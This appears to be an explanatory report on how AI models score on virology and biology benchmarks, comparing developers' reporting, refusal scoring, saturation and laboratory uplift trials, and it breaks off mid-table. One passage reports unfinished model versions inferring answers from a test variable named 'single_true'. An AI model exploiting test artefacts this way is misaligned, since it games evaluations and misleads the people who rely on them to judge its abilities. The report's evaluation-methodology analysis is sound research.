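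## Why does the same test give different scores in different reports?

In August 2026, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, reported that Grok 4.6 answered 67.4% of the Virology Capabilities Test correctly. The highest score in SecureBio's April results was 52.0%, for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in SecureBio's next report. Either Grok 4.6 is well ahead of models that already outscored every virologist tested, or xAI and SecureBio ran the test differently.

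xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) devotes only a few lines to the score. xAI describes the VCT as a set of multimodal problems, meaning text combined with images, and ran it at the model's "high" thinking setting without the safeguards that it uses in production. It doesn't give the number of questions or runs, the answer format, the tools or a human score for comparison. For most of the coding tests in the same document, xAI names an outside company that ran them. It names none for the VCT.

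xAI also reports 47.8% on something it calls "Biosecurity VCT". The name suggests a subset of the VCT, but xAI describes an internal companion test that mixes requests a model should refuse with requests it should answer, and combines both in one accuracy figure. A model presumably earns credit on the first kind by refusing. The score therefore mixes knowledge of virology with caution, and nobody should compare it with a virologist's.

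Judging by the percentages, xAI probably ran all 322 VCT questions once, including those with images. Grok 4.6 and its predecessor, Grok 4.5, scored 67.4% and 65.5% on the VCT, and 47.8% and 44.1% on the companion test. All four scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 322 (217, 211, 154 and 142). Only about a third of percentages with one decimal place do, so four matches would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. A single run of the 101 text-only questions couldn't produce 67.4% or 65.5%, although an average over several runs could. Because the companion test scores also fit 322 questions, xAI may have built that test from the same material.

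### One answer or several

Guessing is less likely to succeed in SecureBio's multiple-response format than on an ordinary multiple-choice question. A model guessing at random has about a 3% chance (1 in 32) of getting a question with five true-or-false statements entirely right, compared with a 20% chance when it picks one option out of five.

The format matters even more for a model with partial knowledge. Suppose a model judges any one statement correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all five statements in a question right 53% of the time (0.88⁵), close to SecureBio's scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If instead exactly one of the five options is correct, and the model picks at random among the options it judges true, or among all five if it judges none true, it will choose correctly about 71% of the time. That is 18 points higher with the same knowledge of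 virology.

A switch to single answers could therefore account for Grok 4.6's whole lead over Sol, but it is unclear whether xAI made one. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) call the VCT an "expert-level multiple-choice benchmark", but people use "multiple-choice" loosely for any test with a list of options. In the Grok 4.6 document, xAI puts "MCQ" (multiple-choice question) in the headings of three other biology tests but not the VCT's.

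If xAI did ask for single answers in those two earlier documents, its comparison with human experts there is meaningless. It compares its models' scores with the 22% that virologists scored in the multiple-response format, but random guessing would score about 20% when picking one answer from five.

### With or without the pictures

xAI's earlier scores came from a smaller test. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published in August 2025, the company used only the text questions, which leaves out 221 of the 322. Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's programming interface, or API. Three months later, xAI gave Grok 4.1 61%, again on text alone.

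Leaving out the questions with images raises the score of a model that reads images badly. For example, a model that answers 60% of the text questions and 48% of the image questions correctly would score 52% on the full test. Grok 4's published 60% in 2025 and GPT-5.5's 52.0% in 2026 could therefore, in principle, belong to equally capable models. A score on the 101 text-only questions is also less precise, with a standard error of nearly 5 points from the choice of questions, compared with nearly 3 for the full test.

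In April 2026, xAI published a table in which Grok 4 scored 55% on VCT instead of 60%. Its other biology scores matched the earlier ones, so something about the VCT run had changed. xAI no longer mentioned a restriction to text, but it was probably still using text questions. Grok 4 scored only 29% on FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, while Grok 4.20 scored 66%, which xAI credits to training on images. If xAI had added images to VCT, two-thirds of the questions would have included one, and Grok 4.20 should have improved there too. It scored 54%, a point lower than Grok 4. The lost five points probably came from something else, such as a new prompt or a different way of marking.

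xAI reported the next score, 65.5%, in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, where it first described the problems as multimodal. The 11.5-point rise over Grok 4.20 might reflect a better model, a new set-up or both. Between the two models, xAI changed at least one other biology test, switching ProtocolQA, which asks for the mistake in a laboratory protocol, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

Other developers have added further versions, so at least four different sets of questions are now called VCT. OpenAI used 350 questions for its own run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Reflection AI used a revised text-only set for Beam.

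### What happens to a refused question

A model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Evaluators can count the refusal as wrong, which measures what a user would get from the model, or leave the question out. The second method gives the refusal-corrected score, the accuracy over only the questions a model agreed to answer:

refusal-corrected score = correct answers ÷ (all questions − refused questions)

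How refusals are scored can change the order of the models. On World Class Bio, its test of rare specialist knowledge, SecureBio reports refusal-corrected scores of 63.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 57.2% for GPT-5.4, 56.2% for GPT-5.2 and 53.2% for the pre-release GPT-5.5. The first three refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. If refusals count as wrong, the scores fall to roughly 53%, 48%, 47% and 51%, and GPT-5.5 moves from fourth place to second. This may be why SecureBio calls GPT-5.5 the second-highest scorer on the test and, in the next sentence, lists three models with higher refusal-corrected scores.

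Correcting a score for refusals can't show how the model would have answered the questions it refused. GPT-5.4's accuracy on all of World Class Bio could be anywhere from 48%, if it would have got every refused question wrong, to 64%, if it would have got them all right. On the human pathogen test, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions, so its range is 35 points wide. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of them, so its range is over 90 points wide.

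Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal, because GPT-5.5 sometimes said it would not help and then helped anyway. In ABLE, SecureBio's test of protein design with specialised AI tools, the refusal-corrected score excludes every run that contains a statement of refusal, even if the model went on to solve part of the task. GPT-5.5 made such a statement in every run of one planning task, so it had no corrected score for that task, although its uncorrected score was above zero.

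None of this explains Grok 4.6's score of 67.4%. GPT-5.5 refused no VCT questions, so its 52.0% is the same under either method of scoring refusals. Any refusals by Grok would have lowered its score if xAI counted them as wrong, and xAI had turned off its production safeguards anyway.

### Software, thinking time and model version

Grok 4 has two VCT scores in a single document. It got 60% through the API, while Grok 4 Web, the version in xAI's consumer apps, got 71% on the same text questions. xAI doesn't explain the difference. The consumer version may have had web search, or instructions that suited the test better. Grok 4 Web probably isn't better overall, since it scored only one point higher on a test of hazardous knowledge and three points lower on BioLP-Bench, which asks models to find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols. The two VCT scores share a model name, questions and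 tester, yet they are 11 points apart, about the same as the gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The harness doesn't always matter this much. SecureBio ran GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's coding software. SecureBio reports a score of about 54% on the VCT without Codex and no score with it. But OpenAI lists 53.5% as Sol's best score in SecureBio's testing, so the Codex run can't have scored higher. Codex is little use for answering a question with a list of statements, and would be more likely to help when the model has to write and run programs.

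Thinking time can also change a score. On an electrical engineering test, xAI reports 53% for Grok 4.6 on its "high" setting and 60% on "xhigh", the next one up. xAI's VCT score for Grok 4.6 comes from high, while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on xhigh. The setting names don't mean the same thing at different companies, but too little thinking time in SecureBio's test is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's lower score.

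The model behind a name can also change. SecureBio had several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment. It reports results for the one that OpenAI said was representative of the launch, and for a helpful-only version of it. On a task about screening DNA orders, the launch version refused to take part and the helpful-only version set a record. A table that listed only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could contain either result.

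A model can also change after release. LatchBio, which tests models on biological tasks, found that the version of Grok 4.6 xAI was serving to customers did significantly better than earlier versions LatchBio had tested. Its benchmark scores models on whether they refuse disguised dangerous requests while completing routine research, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean the model knew more virology. xAI says its own results come from the final deployed version unless it states otherwise.

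SecureBio avoided one comparison for this kind of reason. When it measured how often GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 refused harmful prompts, GPT-5.4 had OpenAI's safety filters on and GPT-5.5 had them off. GPT-5.5 refused less often, but SecureBio drew no conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse in public use.

### Two scores for GPT-5.5

Even SecureBio's own figures for one model don't always agree. GPT-5.5's score on World Class Bio was 53.2% in April 2026 but 59.7% in OpenAI's account of the later assessment. SecureBio's later post fits the higher figure, since it puts Sol's 68% about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. Measured from the April figure, Sol's gain would be about 15 points, which would make models seem to be improving faster.

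Chance is unlikely to explain the 6.5-point rise, which equals about six of World Class Bio's 96 questions. SecureBio ran the questions at least ten times, and the margin of error for GPT-5.5's average was 0.6 points. If both assessments used the same 96 questions, the choice of questions doesn't explain the rise either.

Refusals can't account for the whole rise either. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions in April. If its 53.2% score includes those refusals as wrong answers, answering all of those questions correctly would raise the score to only 58.1%. If the score excludes them, it would rise to about 55.5% at most.

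The Codex harness also seems unlikely to explain the difference. SecureBio labels Sol's result as a Codex run in its chart, but reports the same 68% without Codex in a footnote. If Codex made almost no difference to Sol's score, there is little reason to think it added six points to GPT-5.5's.

That leaves the model version and the marking. A change of version has the most support in the sources. The April score is for a pre-release checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at a particular stage of training), while the later post calls GPT-5.5 OpenAI's previous flagship, which suggests the released model. But SecureBio doesn't say that it tested the released version, or that this caused the rise. The marking could also have changed. SecureBio marks World Class Bio's free-form answers against a list of what each must and must not contain, and a more lenient marker would raise every model's score.

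The older models' scores could help separate these explanations. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% in April. If its score is about the same in the newer results, GPT-5.5 itself probably changed between the tests. If its score rose about as much as GPT-5.5's, the marking or the questions probably changed. The VCT is less prone to this problem because its multiple-response questions have a fixed answer key.

### What developers disclose

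The table compares xAI's published scores with SecureBio's run of GPT-5.5.

| Model | VCT accuracy | Questions | Answer format as described | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (API) | 60% | Text only | Not stated | Expert average, 22.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 61% | Text only | Multiple-choice | Expert average, 22% |
| Grok 4.20 | 54% | Not stated | Multiple-choice | Expert average, 22% |
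| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | Multimodal, number not stated | Not stated | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | Multimodal, number not stated | Not stated | None |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release, run by SecureBio) | 52.0% | All 322, with images | Multiple-response | Percentile among virologists |

xAI has become less informative about people. It gave the experts' average for its models up to Grok 4.20 but not for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6. In the documents for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, it also warned that human baselines probably underestimate specialists with experience in the area of a question. That is a fair warning about most biology benchmarks. It has less force for the VCT, because SecureBio gave each virologist questions from their own declared specialities.

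OpenAI discloses more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it reports its own result, SecureBio's result, the size of the human panel, and the score of a virologist at the 78th percentile. Readers can therefore see how much the two results differ and get some idea of how widely the virologists' scores varied.

Anthropic also uses the test. In the safety document for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) credits the Center for AI Safety with contributing to its "VCT CB-1 evaluation", where CB-1 is one of the company's own categories of chemical and biological risk. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists an earlier Anthropic score on the VCT, 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4's higher score of 60% doesn't show that xAI was ahead, because Grok 4 answered only the text questions.

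TakeOverBench chose the VCT because it is, in Anthropic's words, "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", which makes it closer to an agreed standard than the alternatives. Sharing the questions helps, but the Grok scores show how much results can still vary when each company runs and marks the test in its own way.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also cited SecureBio's tests, though the Gemini scores in SecureBio's rankings come from SecureBio's own runs. In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, and judged Google DeepMind's and Meta's reports even less comprehensive. They knew of no biological evaluations from xAI, so the Grok 4 document two months later was an improvement. They also complained more broadly that developers often leave out details that would be safe to publish,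 such as how they drew out a model's full ability and whether they tried hard enough. That complaint still applies to xAI's latest VCT scores.

### When two percentiles can be compared

Comparing percentiles requires a closer match between evaluations than comparing accuracies does, because a percentile depends on the virologists' answers as well as the model's. Two models' percentiles are comparable only if the evaluator keeps all of the following the same.

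- **The virologists and their matched subsets.** A model that outscores everyone on a panel of 12 has passed a weaker test than one that outscores everyone on a panel of 36.
- **The questions within each subset.** If an evaluator drops the images, a virologist's score has to come from text questions alone. At the VCT's overall proportions, a subset of ten would shrink to about three, and luck would decide many of the comparisons.
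- **The answer format and marking, for people as well as models.** A model that picks one option can't be ranked against virologists who had to mark every statement correctly.
- **The treatment of refusals.** If an evaluator leaves out the questions that a model refused, the virologist's answers to them have to go too. Otherwise the model sits a shorter and perhaps easier test than the person.
- **The model's set-up.** This covers the version, filters, thinking time, tools and number of runs. A helpful-only version's percentile describes what the model can do, and may be far above what the public version will provide.

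SecureBio's dashboard should meet most of these conditions because its pipeline is standardised, though a change of model version or a large number of refusals could still distort a comparison. xAI's 67.4% for Grok 4.6 may well be high enough to beat the whole panel, as GPT-5.5 did with 52.0%, but nobody can assign Grok 4.6 a percentile until someone runs it under the same conditions and compares it with each virologist.

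## What is left to measure once a model outscores every virologist?

If SecureBio ran Grok 4.6 under its own conditions and the model outscored the whole panel, its percentile would be 100, like that of the three models that have already done so. The percentile can't separate stronger models from weaker ones once they all outscore everyone on the panel.

Accuracy on the same questions still separates models that outscore every virologist. SecureBio's posts on pre-release testing end with Sol, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes SecureBio's scores for Astra, the flagship that followed in September. Astra set a record of 57.8% on the VCT, against 53.5% for Sol and 52.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gives no percentile for Astra, but it would almost certainly be 100 again, even though Astra's lead over Sol is nearly three times Sol's lead over GPT-5.5.

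SecureBio could give the percentile room to rise by comparing models with stronger experts, such as heads of virology laboratories or groups of virologists working together. But models might soon outscore them too. The imaginary committee of five virologists who vote on every statement would score about 54%, and Astra already scores higher.

### What the models still get wrong

Astra missed 42% of the test, or about 136 questions if it refused none. Some of these questions may be hard, and others may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

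Because the marking is all-or-nothing, many of Astra's failures could come from misjudging a single statement. On questions with five independent statements, a model that judged 90% of them correctly would score 59%.

By the same arithmetic, even a few errors in the answer keys would hold scores down. If the keys were wrong about one statement in 50, a flawless virologist or model would score 90%. With one error in 20 the score would be 77%, and with one in 10 it would be 59%, about where Astra is now. There is no evidence that the VCT's keys are that bad, but the highest attainable score is probably somewhat below 100%.

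SecureBio reported that models consistently disagreed with a few of the experts' answers, but it didn't say how many or who was right. A model that is guessing tends to change its answer from one run to the next, so one that keeps giving the same rejected answer either has a misconception or is correct and the answer key is wrong. Agreement between several models doesn't settle which, since they learned from much the same literature and could share the misconception.

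GPT-5.5 seems to miss mostly the same VCT questions on every run. If the 0.3-point margin that SecureBio gives for its score is the standard error over ten runs, the number of correct answers varied by only about three questions from run to run. A question that GPT-5.5 got wrong on one run would then have only about a 6% chance of being answered correctly on another. More attempts would therefore hardly help, and to score higher, the model would have to learn something new or someone would have to correct the answer key.

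Later models' results can help separate hard questions from flawed ones. Astra scored 14 points higher than o3, so it matched the key on at least 45 questions that o3 had missed. Most of those questions were probably just hard. But this comparison can't show what is wrong with a question on which no model has matched the key. For those questions, SecureBio could ask new virologists to choose between the key's answer and the answer on which the leading models agree, without telling them which is which.

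Accuracy can saturate too. OpenAI suspects this has happened on one of its own tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the differences between models' scores are noise. It reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, scored highest in the GPT-5.6 family at 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct, and that the older GPT-5.5 scored higher still. On the VCT, accuracy probably hasn't saturated yet, because OpenAI's three latest flagships still rank in order of release.

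### New questions from experts

The obvious remedy is to write new questions, and SecureBio has revised the VCT. In a note published with Donoughe's post in July 2026, Ben Mueller announced that VCT-2 would be out soon. OpenAI lists a score of 57.7% for Astra on "VCT-v2", so SecureBio was using the new test by September. Reflection AI tested its Beam model on a revised VCT from July, which is probably the same test. Neither Mueller nor OpenAI explains what SecureBio changed.

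The scores suggest that VCT-2 is about as hard as the original. Astra's scores on the two versions differ by a tenth of a point, and the experts' average in Reflection AI's report was 21.1%, compared with 22.1% on the first version. Correcting a large number of faulty answer keys should have raised Astra's score, unless SecureBio also made the test harder. VCT-2 may well have more accurate answer keys, or questions that no model has seen in training. But if experts average about 21% and Astra scores nearly 58%, the new version is unlikely to make the percentile useful again.

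SecureBio tried to stay ahead of the models with World Class Bio, a test of much rarer knowledge. In the note with Donoughe's post, Mueller compares it to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says SecureBio built it to detect when a model can stand in for a scientist with rare, specialised expertise. Its 96 questions often depend on insights that are unpublished or hard to find by searching. Because the answers are free-form, a model can't pick up hints from a list of options or benefit from blind guessing.

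Mueller says experts score under 15% on World Class Bio, while SecureBio reports 68% for Sol. Sol's score could still rise by about 32 points, but several models already outscore every expert, so a model's percentile among experts would be as uninformative here as on the VCT. Questions about rarer knowledge were never likely to make the comparison with experts useful again, because most experts will miss an answer that only a handful of scientists know, even in their own field.

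Rare knowledge is also harder to check, because few people are qualified to review the answers. SecureBio keeps the test private, so outsiders can't help, and readers have to trust that the rubric is sound.

Astra's result on World Class Bio raises a further doubt about what the test measures. Astra scored 61.6% and Sol 67.6% in the same document, a difference of about six questions. Astra was also slightly behind Sol on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It may be worse than Sol at obscure biology but better at virology troubleshooting. Or the scores may depend partly on the marking and on which questions each model refused, since OpenAI's figures leave out refused questions.

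### Many tests in one number

SecureBio can combine a saturated test with harder ones instead of replacing it. Its dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, an overall score that SecureBio says uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe that method. They give each model a number for its ability, C, and each test a number for its difficulty, D, on the same scale. An S-shaped curve links the two:

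score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model's expected score is 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. The score approaches 100% for much abler models and 0% for much weaker ones, and the slope, a, sets how quickly it rises in between. The method resembles item response theory, which compares people who sat different exams. Item response theory gives every question its own difficulty, but Ho and colleagues use only a model's average score on each whole test.

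In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 2. The easy test has a difficulty of 1 and the hard test a difficulty of 3.

| | Ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 50% | Not taken |
| Model Q | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model R | 3 | Not taken | 50% |

Model P scored 50% on the easy test, and model R scored 50% on the hard one. Model Q took both, so its scores can be used to compare the two tests. With this slope, a score of 88% puts Q one unit above the easy test, and 12% puts it one unit below the hard test. The hard test is therefore two units harder than the easy one, and R's ability is two units higher than P's. In practice nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They left out models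 with scores on three tests or fewer, because those models provide too little overlap between tests.

The index covers a far wider range of ability than the percentile. On the easy test, R would score 98%, only 10 points above Q, but on the hard test it leads Q by 38 points. As the VCT becomes less able to distinguish between models, a harder test can replace it while keeping index scores comparable over time.

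A legislator knows roughly what it means to outscore every virologist, but an ability score is much harder to understand. Ho and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a score of 3 means, and suggest comparing it with a familiar gap, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Few people know how large that gap is in virology. SecureBio could add a human reference point, since the formula works equally well for people who have taken several of the tests. Its announcement of the index doesn't mention one.

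A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test but worse on one involving images. In biology, Astra's gain on the VCT and its loss on World Class Bio would partly cancel out. The choice of tests matters too, because splitting one test into two similar halves doubles its weight. If SecureBio included the VCT, VCT-2 and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test separately, practical virology could dominate the index.

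The index also doesn't correct errors in answer keys, which, as Ho and colleagues point out, limit the score a model can reach. Suppose these errors limited every model to 80% on a test with a slope of 2. Based on that test alone, even a flawless model would be rated only 0.7 units above the test's difficulty. Other tests in the index could correct the estimate, but only if their own keys were accurate.

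### Letting experiments supply the answers

Donoughe argues that answer keys will become the main problem. Once models outperform the most capable scientists, he says, those scientists can no longer supply reliable answers, and tests built from their knowledge will be unable to measure further improvement.

The VCT's percentiles don't show that models have reached this stage. A model can outscore every virologist working alone and still know less than the group that wrote and checked the answer key. The question writers may also have seen in their own laboratories which remedy worked.

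Donoughe proposes setting tasks that people can't do but can check. For example, mathematicians can verify a proof that none of them could have found. In biology, a model can predict the result of a new experiment, and researchers can compare the prediction with the actual result. He calls living systems a "limitless well" of such tasks and says that SecureBio's work on them is promising so far.

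OpenAI already uses several tests of this kind. For one, Dyno Therapeutics measured how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy package themselves into their protein shells. The model gets 5,000 results and ranks 1,100 other variants. For another, Velocity Bio supplied unpublished measurements of 411 mutations in SHP2, a human protein. The model gets about half the results and predicts the rest. The table compares OpenAI's last three flagship models on these tests and on two of SecureBio's.

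| Test | Source of the answers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (accuracy) | Panel of virologists | 52.0% | 53.5% | 57.8% | Experts' average, 22.1% |
| World Class Bio (accuracy) | Experts' rubric | 53.2% or 59.7% | 67.6% | 61.6% | Experts, under 15% |
| Virus packaging (rank correlation) | Laboratory measurements | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.528 | OpenAI's threshold, 0.600 |
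| SHP2 mutations (R², the share of variation predicted) | Laboratory measurements | Not given | 0.30 | 0.40 | OpenAI's threshold, 0.60 |

The three models' results on virus packaging are nearly identical, while their VCT scores rose by almost six points. OpenAI changed the set-up slightly before testing Astra. Astra did improve on SHP2, but it remained below OpenAI's threshold on both tests and on two others that use unpublished data about viruses. Better troubleshooting advice evidently doesn't guarantee better predictions, so the experimental tests measure something that the percentile misses. They also leave plenty of room for higher scores, although no model can be expected to predict perfectly, because biological measurements vary even when a laboratory repeats the same experiment.

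Experts no longer write the answers to these tests, and there is no human score to compare with a model's. No biologist could rank 1,100 protein shells by eye, so OpenAI has to decide what result would be worrying. OpenAI says that setting thresholds for its newest tests is difficult, and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to do so.

Two tests that OpenAI has retired show how easily such a design can fail. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bound to a target, without being told how many did. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that only one did, because a variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name. In the other, the model designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to certain proteins, and a second AI model predicted how well they would. OpenAI concluded that it would become increasingly hard to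 tell real improvement from skill at copying the second model's mistakes. A predicted result can be wrong, just as an expert's answer can, so testers have to run the experiment.

A test can sometimes include both an experimental check and a human comparison. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench, which tests what models can do rather than what they know. One task is to write code for a laboratory robot. PhD biologists averaged 24% on the benchmark, Mueller says, and leading models matched or beat them. SecureBio ran only one AI-written protocol on a real robot, and sequencing confirmed that it joined the DNA fragments correctly. Checking every answer this way would cost far more than marking a list of statements.

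Donoughe concedes that experiments can't settle everything. He says the value of a model's new idea, judgement, research direction or theory may become clear only much later and in many indirect ways, and that the most consequential science is of this kind. SecureBio came close to testing such work when GPT-5.5 proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. But if the model had proposed something quite different, the comparison couldn't have shown whether its plan was better or worse than the researchers'.

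## Does outscoring virologists on paper help people in the laboratory?

Even a better test of a model doesn't measure how much the model helps the person using it. In the summer of 2025, 153 beginners spent eight weeks working in a laboratory, half with AI models and half with only the internet. The AI group completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than the other group. The models they used included o3, which had outscored 94% of the virologists on the VCT.

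For a high VCT score to mean danger, four things have to be true:

1. The model knows how to solve practical problems in virology.
2. A user can get that knowledge out of the model.
3. The user can carry out the work in a laboratory.
4. The work leads to harm, because someone makes a dangerous pathogen and releases it.

The VCT tests only whether the model has the knowledge, and SecureBio doesn't claim that it measures danger.

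A model that can't work out why a virus culture failed can't help a beginner with that problem, but a model that can work it out may or may not help. In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, Luca Righetti writes that companies could use biology benchmarks to help rule out risk as long as models scored below experts. Since models now outscore experts on most of these tests, he considers benchmarks insufficient on their own.

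### Can a beginner get the answer out of a model?

AI models helped non-scientists outscore experts on some written tests, but not all. With internet searches alone, the non-scientists scored 5.1% on the VCT. When Zhang and colleagues also gave them AI models, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. On the molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% with AI models, below the experts' 32.5%.

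Zhang and colleagues say that, across all their tests, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. Accuracy itself was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

Models alone often outscored novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of people using models. On the VCT, o3 alone scored 43.8% in SecureBio's run, while novices who could consult o3 and several other models scored 27.7%, though perhaps not on the same questions. Most participants (83%) tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. A beginner who overrules a more accurate model will often replace a right answer with a wrong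 one.

Only ten people answered these written questions, while another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, did longer tasks that involved programming. Each of the ten did some tasks with AI and some without, which reduces the effect of differences between them, but ten people can't represent everyone who might misuse a model. For each question, a virologist had also already noticed what was wrong, picked out the relevant facts and put them into technical language, so the novice only had to pass the question on to the model. A beginner whose cells were dying in the laboratory would have to do all of that alone.

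Safeguards did little to stop these novices. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. But many of the questions concern everyday laboratory methods, which developers have little reason to block. The models also date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5 for general use with additional safeguards meant to block high-risk biology tasks.

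### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial with 153 beginners is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it for Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

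Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their VCT scores, so the trial comes close to directly testing how much models with such scores help beginners.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling rings of DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which imitated the main steps in building a virus from its genetic code. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

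Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement.

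The AI group showed some signs of an advantage. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

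Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely, though the probability of some benefit was about 86% under this model. The estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, so there is no sign that small gains multiplied from one task to the next.

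The trial was easier than real misuse would be in some ways and harder in others. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory with the materials already bought, and they did the tasks separately instead of running one project from start to finish. But they had only 156 hours, while a determined person might spend a year, and they could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association that supported the VCT, also helped fund the trial. Its members would probably welcome a finding of little benefit. But Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance and wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which group, so a funder's preference had little opportunity to affect the main result.

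### Why the gain was smaller in the laboratory

Novices with AI scored more than five times as high on the VCT as those without it, but in the laboratory, models of the same generation made people perhaps 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the exact ratio between these figures isn't meaningful, but the difference is too large to ignore.

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't use a model's advice as an expert would, because they may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Several of the outside experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least. But one cautioned, according to Anthropic, that people may simply fail to spot errors outside their own field.

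Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs are an obvious way to ask about cells that look unhealthy and two-thirds of VCT questions include an image. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have been enough.

For the DNA assembly task, participants needed the models to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments, but the models often produced incorrect ones. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. As the weeks passed, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single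 model.

A smaller study gives some idea of how models mislead beginners. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have. o1 didn't do this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

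Three of the five people with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who worked without it. If o1 had made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to o1 about one time in four. The results after a second attempt are less clear, because the paper puts the internet group's total at three out of five but its description of the two attempts accounts for only two successes. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and argue that such experiments should look for how AI helps or fails, because few will ever be large enough for a firm statistical result.

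### Biologists with doctorates

A trained biologist should be better than a student at spotting bad advice. Anthropic tested this on paper, in trials it reports in the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview. It gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

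The table shows the results alongside each model's VCT accuracy. Anthropic ran the VCT itself, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with SecureBio's. The VCT score for Opus 4.5 is the one TakeOverBench lists.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures | Model's VCT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 48% |
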